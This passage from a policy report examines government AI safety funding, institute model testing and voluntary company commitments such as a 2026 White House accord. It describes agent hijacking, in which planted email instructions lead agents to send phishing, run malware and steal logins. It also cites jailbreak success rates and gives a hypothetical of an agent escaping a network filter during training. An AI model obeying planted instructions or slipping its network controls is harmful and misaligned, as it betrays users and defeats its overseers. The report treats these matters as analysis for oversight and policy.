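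The £5 million Challenge Fund, which AISI opened in March 2025, is smaller and more practical. It supports work on preventing misuse, keeping AI systems under human oversight and protecting critical systems such as energy grids and financial markets. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* says that applicants needed to offer concrete security solutions and that AISI would announce the winners within 12 weeks. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* describes a two-stage selection process, again with a research sponsor. An earlier scheme, which the government first announced at the 2024 Seoul summit, made 20 awards for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI failures, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

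| UK scheme | Total | Size of each grant | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | At most £4 million for the first 20 | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | At least 25 if fully spent |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | About 60 |

The AI Security Institute also expects grant recipients to report on their spending and progress and to attend regular meetings. This lets it notice when a project has stalled or spent its money on something else. The Institute learns much less from these reports and meetings about whether the research makes AI safer. A team could deliver every proof it promised and then find that the proofs don't apply to the models companies build.

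### Company money and independence

OpenAI supplies £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about 21%. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, but the UK government gave no separate figures for them, so the total share from companies is probably somewhat higher. The rest comes from governments, philanthropists and private investors.

OpenAI says that its money does not influence which projects the fund chooses and only lets the fund support more of the projects that have passed its checks. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, AISI selects projects through its existing process, while Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers OpenAI's grant. This arrangement keeps a donor from choosing who receives its money. The fund's advisory board includes a researcher from Google DeepMind,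 but also several academics and the head of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation outside the large companies.

A donor can also have influence without choosing projects. AISI would lose substantial funding if OpenAI did not give again, so its staff have some reason to avoid funding work that would embarrass the company. This risk seems fairly small for the Alignment Project, because a theorem about the limits of oversight is not about any one developer. The risk would be more serious if OpenAI paid a fifth of the cost of testing its own models.

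The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will rely more heavily on companies. It has £100 million of public money and will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, especially when they have spare computing power. But the lab may still build its methods around the two companies' models and find them expensive to replace when the credits run out. HM Treasury says the lab will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats, which creates less of a conflict of interest than if it had to judge its suppliers' safety.

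### Research agencies

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research, much as DARPA does for the US military. Its Safeguarded AI programme funds research into ways to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes research teams working on formal verification, probabilistic programming and category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. ARIA lists the programme as open for funding.

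Formal verification means proving that a system always meets a written specification. Ordinary tests can check only some of the situations a system might face. If an AI system controlled part of an electricity grid, engineers could simulate a million days without an overload and still miss a combination of weather and demand that would cause one. A proof would cover every situation that the mathematical description of the grid allows.

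However, the proof is only as good as the description. If the engineers leave out a way a power line can fail, the guarantee doesn't cover it. A limit on electric current is also much easier to specify than a rule that a general-purpose assistant must not manipulate its user. This approach therefore looks more promising for narrow, well-understood tasks, at least at first.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, has far more money than any of these schemes. Congress gave it $8.8 billion for fiscal 2026 after the Trump administration proposed a 57% cut. According to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*, the sum would support 10,000 new awards. AI safety's share can't be determined from the total, but even 0.1% would be $8.8 million, nearly as much as CAISSI's appropriation. A cut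 to general science funding could therefore harm safety research more than a small change in CAISSI's budget.

The American government also supports research by providing computing power. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, gives university researchers and students access to computing, data and software. In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would make it permanent, Roll Call reports. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, said he was concerned that rising costs might leave advanced research to large companies working behind closed doors. The resource supports AI research in general, including work on capabilities as well as safety.

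### What the institutes have found

One of CAISI's most detailed public results is a 2025 comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

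The models differed much more in security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make it abandon the user's task and work for the attacker. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

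A gap between 94% and 8% is unlikely to come from chance or small differences in method. A business could reasonably use the result when choosing a model to handle its email. But the figures cover only one common technique, which American developers may have trained their models to resist, and they don't measure how those models would fare against a new one.

President Trump had directed the institute, in his AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates". The institute also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with whether an agent is easy to hijack. This political context doesn't make the security figures wrong, but it makes independent replication more valuable. Outsiders can only partly replicate the study because some of the benchmarks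 are private.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how quickly dangerous abilities spread from closed models, whose developers control access to them, to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. AISI compared the two on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

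This helps show how much protection a closed model's safeguards can provide. Suppose a company trains its new model to refuse requests to break into computer networks. If an open-weight model with similar abilities appears five months later, an attacker can use that one and remove any safeguards it has. The refusals would then have given defenders about five months to fix weaknesses. This period has become shorter according to AISI's figures, although they cover only cyber abilities and a few models.

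AISI has also published a study in *Science* that used large-scale experiments to test how conversational AI persuades people. Developers have less reason to pay for this sort of research, since the people it protects are often not their customers.

### Whether developers act on the tests

With each major model, developers publish a document, usually called a system card, that describes the model's abilities and how it was tested. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered. These cards are useful evidence that the UK's spending produces results, since the developers themselves credit AISI with the discoveries. Transformer also says that AISI routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies miss.

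A listed vulnerability may still be open, though. Showing that a test reduced risk requires knowing what the developer changed and whether the attack still worked afterwards. It also matters whether the repair stops similar attacks. If AISI found a phrase that got past a safeguard, the developer could block that phrase in an afternoon, but attackers might find a new one just as quickly. Redesigning the safeguard so that a whole family of attacks failed would be far more valuable, but both repairs would count as fixing what AISI found.

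The same cards listed no vulnerabilities from CAISSI. This may be because CAISSI has a smaller staff, or it may have given its findings to companies or agencies in private. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISSI was capable of sophisticated testing, and OpenAI has asked the government to give it more resources and responsibilities. This support is evidence of good technical work, but OpenAI also has an interest in CAISSI doing the testing, because the main alternative was testing by national security officials, who might be quicker to delay a release.

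### Pay and access

Testing advanced models requires experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and he suggested bringing them into government for limited "tours of duty". Short stays would give the institute current knowledge of how companies build models, but they could also make some staff reluctant to criticise a company that might employ them next. H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of critical technical experts. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but he withdrew that amendment as well, according to Roll Call.

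Burns's removal shows a different difficulty in recruitment, which is that a government quarrelling with a frontier developer may distrust its former employees. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of these developers, so such distrust leaves fewer suitable candidates for a post that already pays less than its private equivalents.

Both institutes also depend on companies for access. UK AISI says that it has priority access to top models, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. These arrangements work well while both sides benefit, since the company gets free expert testing. But a company that dislikes the results could provide its next model later, allow less time for testing, or refuse to let testers examine the model with its safeguards off. This gives an institute a reason to write less bluntly about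 what it finds.

Private evaluators may further weaken the position of government testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted the use of outside firms to check their safety practices, though the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit those firms' access or do without their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies were also hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a government, unlike a private firm, can combine a test with secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. That advantage is strongest for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where much of the evidence is secret.

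AISI has kept publishing, but its independence also depends partly on the goodwill of ministers. It is a directorate of DSIT, which wants people and businesses to use more AI. When DSIT launched the Challenge Fund, it promoted the research partly as a way to raise public confidence and speed up adoption. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Her role probably helps AISI to be heard, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI has. Her role also places AISI close to the politicians who would decide what to do about an unwelcome finding.

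### Results that stay in a drawer

A change of government can keep research from the public even after it has been funded and completed. In October 2024 NIST and Humane Intelligence, a company that tests AI systems, organised a two-day red-teaming exercise in Arlington, Virginia, in which participants attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that participants found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by producing false information or exposing private data. The systems included Meta's Llama model and a tool for generating video avatars.

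The exercise also revealed gaps in NIST's guidance on assessing AI risks, according to MPost. NIST completed the report near the end of the Biden administration but had not published it by August 2025, which MPost attributes to possible conflicts with the new administration's policies. If MPost's account is right, the companies that took part learned about their weaknesses, but others following the same guidance had no chance to learn from its faults. The new administration's own AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, called for a government hackathon to test AI systems for many of the same things.

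### The missing measure of effect

The budgets, awards and findings show what governments bought, but none of them measures what difference the spending made compared with what would have happened without it. The Challenge Fund tried to account for this in advance by giving priority to work that would not happen without a grant. The rule is sensible, but applicants have an incentive to say they need the money, and AISI could not easily check whether another funder would have paid for the work.

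The Alignment Project would allow a better test, because AISI could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, who were probably similar before the awards. The grants made little difference to whether the work happened if most of the losers carried out their projects anyway, but probably mattered a great deal if they dropped the work or left the field. With only about 60 winners, the study could detect a large effect but might miss a modest one. It would also measure only whether more research took place, and it might take years to find out whether developers used any of it.

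For model testing, the missing information is mostly about how much sooner government testers find flaws than others would. If AISI finds a flaw that the developer's own staff would have found a week later, its test makes little difference unless the company was about to release the model that week. If criminals would otherwise have been the first to find the flaw, the discovery could be worth more than the institute's annual budget. Developers could help settle this by recording whether they already knew about each flaw that a government tester reported, and how long they took to fix it.

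## How voluntary standards are meant to change what companies do

A voluntary standard reduces risk only if companies act differently because of it. After someone drafts the standard and executives sign it, staff have to change how they train or test models, and the company has to show outsiders what it has done. A company that breaks its commitment may face no consequences. A standard can fail at any of these steps, usually because the company loses more by keeping its commitment than by breaking it.

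### A two-company example

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to be careful with a new model, for example by testing it for two more months. Being careful costs a company 3 in lost sales and staff time. It also gives A and B a benefit of 2 each, because an accident at either would frighten customers away from both.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
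| A is careless | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both companies are careful, each gains 2 from its own care and 2 from the other's, and gives up 3, for a net gain of 1. If only A is careful, A gains 2 and gives up 3, for a net loss of 1, while B gains 2 and gives up nothing.

If A expects B to be careful, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. If A expects B to be careless, A gets −1 by being careful and 0 by being careless. A does better by 1 in both cases if it is careless, and B faces the same choice. Both companies are therefore careless and get 0, although each would get 1 if both were careful.

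A penalty for staying out changes these numbers, but a pledge alone doesn't, because a company loses nothing by signing. If a careless company's expected penalty is more than 1, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the other company does, and both join. The expected penalty is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If a scandal would mean a loss of 5, a 15% chance of discovery isn't enough, because the expected penalty is only 0.75. A 25% chance is enough, because it raises the expected penalty to 1.25. The penalty also has to apply to a company that signs but stays careless.

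The cost of care may depend on what a company's rival does. Suppose care costs 3 if the rival is also careful but 4 if it is careless, because a careless rival takes customers during the delay. A company will then match a careful rival only if the expected penalty for carelessness is above 1, and will be careful alone only if it is above 2. If the expected penalty is 1.5, each company will be careful only if it expects the other to be. Signing a standard together can help by giving each company some reason to expect that.

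Companies also face this choice again with every new model. Suppose each company is careful until the other cheats, and careless from then on. Without any outside penalty, a company that cheats gets 2 once and nothing afterwards, while one that stays careful gets 1 every time. Staying careful is the better choice if a company values each round more than half as much as the one before. But each company has to be able to see what the other is doing, which is one reason for disclosure. The arrangement also fails if the companies believe that the first to build a sufficiently powerful system will win everything, since later rounds would hardly matter.

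### Pressures that replace legal penalties

Much of the pressure on AI companies comes from people whose custom or work they need. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and used to work on AI policy at Google, discussed these incentives in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). He thought the biggest was that people are more willing to use a product if they trust the company behind it. There is a good deal of distrust to overcome. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published in September 2026, three-quarters of Americans said AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*

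Reputation is a weak incentive when customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. Large customers are better placed to tell, because they can ask for evidence before signing a contract. California has a certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state. The law firm analysis *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) cites this framework as an example of how a standard with a narrow purpose can raise expectations across a market.

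Mehta also said that many people inside the companies worry about the risks, and that they often see more advanced models than the public does. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and a public resignation can embarrass a company. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 to air his concerns, his post prompted many warnings about AI. But employees who own shares in their company lose money when it delays a product.

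Insurers can use a recognised standard to judge how careful a company is, and charge a careless one more or refuse to cover it. This works best for accidents common enough to price. A catastrophe could do far more damage than a company could pay for, so the premium would reflect only part of the harm.

A voluntary framework can be used in a negligence suit even against a company that never signed it. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that frameworks with many participants tend to become the standard of care in practice, so a plaintiff could cite one to argue that a company was negligent. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect safety. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after harm has occurred.

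Consumer-protection law can apply to a company's broken promise before any accident happens. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public commitment may be deceiving its customers. Mehta called this the main way he knew of to enforce such commitments. The threat is fairly mild, since the FTC's usual remedy for a first offence is an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order. The law also doesn't cover companies that make no promises, and it may encourage lawyers to make promises vaguer.

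Companies may also behave well because they expect a law if they don't. That depends on whether legislators seem likely to act, and Mehta did not think the government was considering such a law for the near future.

### The main texts before 2026

The texts that companies have signed or adopted since 2023 differ a good deal in what they require and in who checks.

| Text | What companies agree to do | Who checks |
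|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Test models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks, label AI-generated content, report publicly on what models can and can't do | Nobody in particular; outsiders judge from what companies publish |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Publish a safety framework, define intolerable risks, and hold back a model if they can't keep it below that level | The company, which promises to be open with outsiders |
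| Company safety frameworks | Test for listed dangerous capabilities and apply listed protections | The company, sometimes with outside testers |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Organise risk work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage | The company; NIST issues no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Run a management system for AI, with named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections | Independent certification bodies, if the company wants a certificate |

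The 2023 commitments covered many subjects but set few dates or measurable targets. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write them, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the Biden administration knew at the time that pledges would not be enough. The administration followed the commitments with an executive order, which Trump later revoked.

The Seoul text gave signatories until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, so anyone could see who had met the deadline. Outsiders find it much harder to check the promise to hold back a dangerous model, because each company chooses its own threshold and runs most of the tests that show whether a model has reached it.

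NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 apply to organisations of every kind, including a bank that uses AI to assess loans. The ISO standard has the strongest outside check of the five, because an auditor examines the company's records and returns every year while the certificate lasts. But the auditor examines only the management system, so a developer could have an excellent procedure for assessing whether its model helps people make biological weapons, with clear responsibilities and complete records, and still decide to accept a high level of risk.

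### The White House Accord

In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down until safeguards could catch up. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he thought the most effective way to do this was to regulate every American frontier developer, with third-party audits and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. About two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that kept the outside audits, left out the slowdown and mentioned legislation only as a later possibility.

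The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes at length the four layers of control that the Accord describes. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent in training gets past a network filter and contacts an outside computer.

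- The company's own controls should detect this. They have to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team finds out whether the controls worked as intended and makes sure someone fixes any fault.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, perhaps by staging similar escapes.
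- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The board committee could be the most useful layer if it works. It gives an auditor someone to warn besides the managers who want to release the model, who might not pass the warning on. But its members still owe their duties to the company, and they would have to be willing to delay a product worth billions of dollars based on a technical report.

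Sanger reports that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts in their development work, with the power to raise the alarm. The third layer is worded more loosely. An external auditor who visited for two weeks each year would seem to satisfy it, whereas an embedded evaluator could watch a training run as it happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had separately committed to embedded evaluators in reply to Amodei.

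Disclosure under the Accord is mainly to a company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. This would change a company's incentives considerably, because it can more easily ignore a bad report that only its directors have read.

The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. His defense has some merit because, in the two-company example, a modest standard that every major rival accepts may reduce risk more than a strict one that only the most careful company adopts.

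### What has happened under the Accord since

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which means by about the start of February 2027.

The Accord itself had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met representatives of all six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House statement:

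| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are an improvement, because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies had only four weeks to find a firm able to examine the most advanced AI systems, so some may choose one they already know. The order is also a little odd, because the companies hire the auditor a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, and the board committee may review compliance with those standards on the day they take effect. The first meetings will probably be better evidence that the committees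 exist than that the controls work.

The Accord sets no consequence for a company that misses these dates. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", and each has a commercial interest in exposing a rival. But a company that complained about another's audit would invite questions about its own. The White House could publicly criticise a company that missed the dates, and the FTC could investigate if the company had told customers it was complying.

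### The executive order on testing frontier models

The US government has a separate voluntary scheme for assessing models before release. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order that set it up, after rejecting an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. The final order was scaled back, and Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

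The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

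The order does not allow this section to be used to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. A company can decline to take part, or take part and still release a model that worries the NSA. But Ropes & Gray expects that companies that decline may face informal pressure, particularly as their peers join. Companies also know that the government has other powers, such as the export restrictions it used against Anthropic that month, so a developer might reasonably prefer to keep officials well informed about its next model.

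The government had still not published the framework by 9 September. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations, urged Trump to release it. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

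Some secrecy is reasonable, as with CAISSI's unpublished assessments, but secrecy weakens most of the pressures that make voluntary standards work. Courts can't hold a company to criteria they have never seen, and Ropes & Gray notes that even developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold.

### Vague wording

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. He criticises the Accord in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. In the part republished by Homeland Security News Wire, he writes that the law requires CFIUS agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. Martin argues that a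 government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise.

The text is slightly firmer than this suggests, because it also states that the companies "are committed to" implementing the controls and audits. That gives the FTC something closer to a promise, but a breach would still be hard to show. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, pointed out that the Accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly criticizes the Accord for letting the companies decide the scope of their own oversight.

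Vague wording lets rivals agree quickly and avoids committing them to a test before anyone knows whether it is a good one. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could supply the detail later. A more useful commitment might require a company to tell its auditor within three days of a model reaching a system outside its test environment. An outsider with access to the records could check that without deciding what "robust" means.

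### Conditions and exits

Some company frameworks allow a developer to relax its protections if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. The clause makes sense in the version of the example where being careful puts a company at a greater disadvantage if its rival is careless, and a company may be more willing to sign if it knows it won't be held to protections its rivals lack. But each company judges for itself whether its rival has been careless. If A wrongly decides that B has cut its testing and cuts its own in response, B then has a good reason to cut its testing too. An independent evaluator could make this less likely by deciding whether the condition had been met.

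Companies can also leave a voluntary standard, or rewrite one of their own, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. The temptation is greatest when the standard matters most, because a promise to hold back a dangerous model doesn't constrain a company until it has one. It would help to require companies to announce their departure six months ahead and give their reasons. A company then couldn't drop the standard just to release a model it had finished that week, and customers, staff and legislators would have time to respond.

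### Evaluators whom companies choose

Companies that sign the Accord choose their own auditors and can presumably replace them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of its assessment, and customers might mistake the result for approval of the whole system.

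Auditors face a version of the two-company problem too. A careful audit costs more and is more likely to produce bad news, so a developer that only wants a certificate will prefer a cheaper firm. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. Both writers are auditors, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so they stand to gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors. But the problem is real, and Congress responded to it in financial auditing in 2002, after Enron collapsed, by creating a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies.

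Even if an auditor is well qualified, a company that receives bad news could hire someone else the following year. Longer contracts would help, as would a rule that only the board committee can dismiss an auditor and must publish its reasons. A pool funded by all the companies, with someone else assigning the auditors, would go further because companies could no longer choose their own.

### Competition law

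Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree to hold back a product, which is the most costly kind of precaution. US antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors that restrict trade. Sharing a method for testing models is unlikely to cause much legal trouble. But if six developers agreed not to release a more capable model for six months, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit supply, and the White House's approval would not necessarily protect them.

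Amodei has called for a narrow waiver from these rules, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Keeping it narrow would be difficult, because companies that delay a dangerous model together also get to sell their existing models for longer without new competition. Officials would have to judge whether the companies wanted safety or less competition. A waiver could limit this risk by covering only delays that are tied to a specific test result, have an end date, and come with a record, open to antitrust authorities, of the companies' discussions. Each company can already delay its own model without a waiver, but a careful company with a careless rival loses 1 while the rival gains 2.

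## How far companies have kept their commitments

The most thorough check on AI companies' promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies that signed the White House's 2023 commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase in the text. For example, three indicators cover the commitment to protect model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The three indicators are whether a company stores its weights securely, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme for detecting insider threats.

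A company got a point only if the researchers found one of its own documents, available by 31 December 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator describes. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363, or about 76%. All four researchers then discussed the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on vaguely worded promises, such as one to work on "protecting children". Each indicator is worth about 3 percentage points, so small differences between companies don't mean much.

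The average score was 53% in the current preprint and 52% in the abstract of the version published in October 2025. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| What companies promised | Average score, % |
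|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92 |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64 |
| Study risks to society | 55 |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53 |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35 |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34 |
| Protect model weights | 17 |

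The preprint gives 17% for protecting weights in its abstract but 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analytics company. The text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but a table gives it full marks. Counting Palantir as zero produces the 17%.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company could have excellent defences against insiders and not disclose them, partly because a description might help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had published evidence for each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

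The companies promised bounties or prizes for outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems, and eight of the 16 scored zero on this commitment. A zero here is more revealing than a zero on a promise that a company could keep in secret. Outsiders must know about a bounty to respond to it, so the lack of public evidence strongly suggests that these companies had no working scheme. Salesforce claimed credit for its existing bug bounty programme, but it hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems.

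Some of the scoring was also generous. Fourteen companies got a full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 developed models that produce them, and the other eight got the points automatically. The eight with such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Every company got a point for joining a forum on sharing information, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US government institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

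The average of 53% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of promises that companies kept. The scores are better evidence of which companies let outsiders check. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced models, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%, though both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off.

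The Forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice, and membership earned most of them a point for sharing information about risks. But its members were also large companies building some of the most advanced models, so they had more safety work to report and more staff to report it. Joining would probably not have raised Adobe's score by 30 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

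All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that let a government institute test their models. Companies seem to have best kept the commitments that customers already rewarded. The testing agreements are more likely to reflect outside pressure, because testing takes staff time and may produce bad news.

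### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments at the summit had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Only 12 companies had one by December 2025, so at least four of the original signatories still seem to have had none ten months after the deadline. Some of them may have stopped building frontier models, but they could have said so.

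A published framework may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers, who work for the AI risk organisation SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Their more serious criticism is that the commitments are so vague that outsiders have difficulty predicting what a company will do, judging whether its plans are adequate, or telling afterwards whether it kept its word.

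These scores are for the promises themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had acted on their promises. A company could score 10% for a modest framework and follow it exactly, or score well for a demanding one and later change it. Anthropic, whose framework had the highest score, rewrote it within three months.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to pause development. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk.

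There is a reasonable argument for the change. A company with a year's lead can delay a model by three months and still release it first. If its rival is only two weeks behind, the company loses customers by delaying that long, and the public is exposed to a similar model from the rival anyway. In that case, a pause by Anthropic would have done little to reduce the risk and might have left less careful companies in front.

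But the new condition removes the commitment when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted the same rule, only the leader would have to pause, and nobody would if two companies were tied for the lead. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead by estimating what its rivals have not yet released.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic would have kept the original commitment if a model had triggered it. The company changed the text openly, so customers and officials know not to rely on a pause. Keeping the old wording and ignoring it would have misled them. Still, the commitment was supposed to make Anthropic's behaviour predictable under pressure, and Anthropic changed it when it thought the pressure made the commitment unreasonable.

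### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

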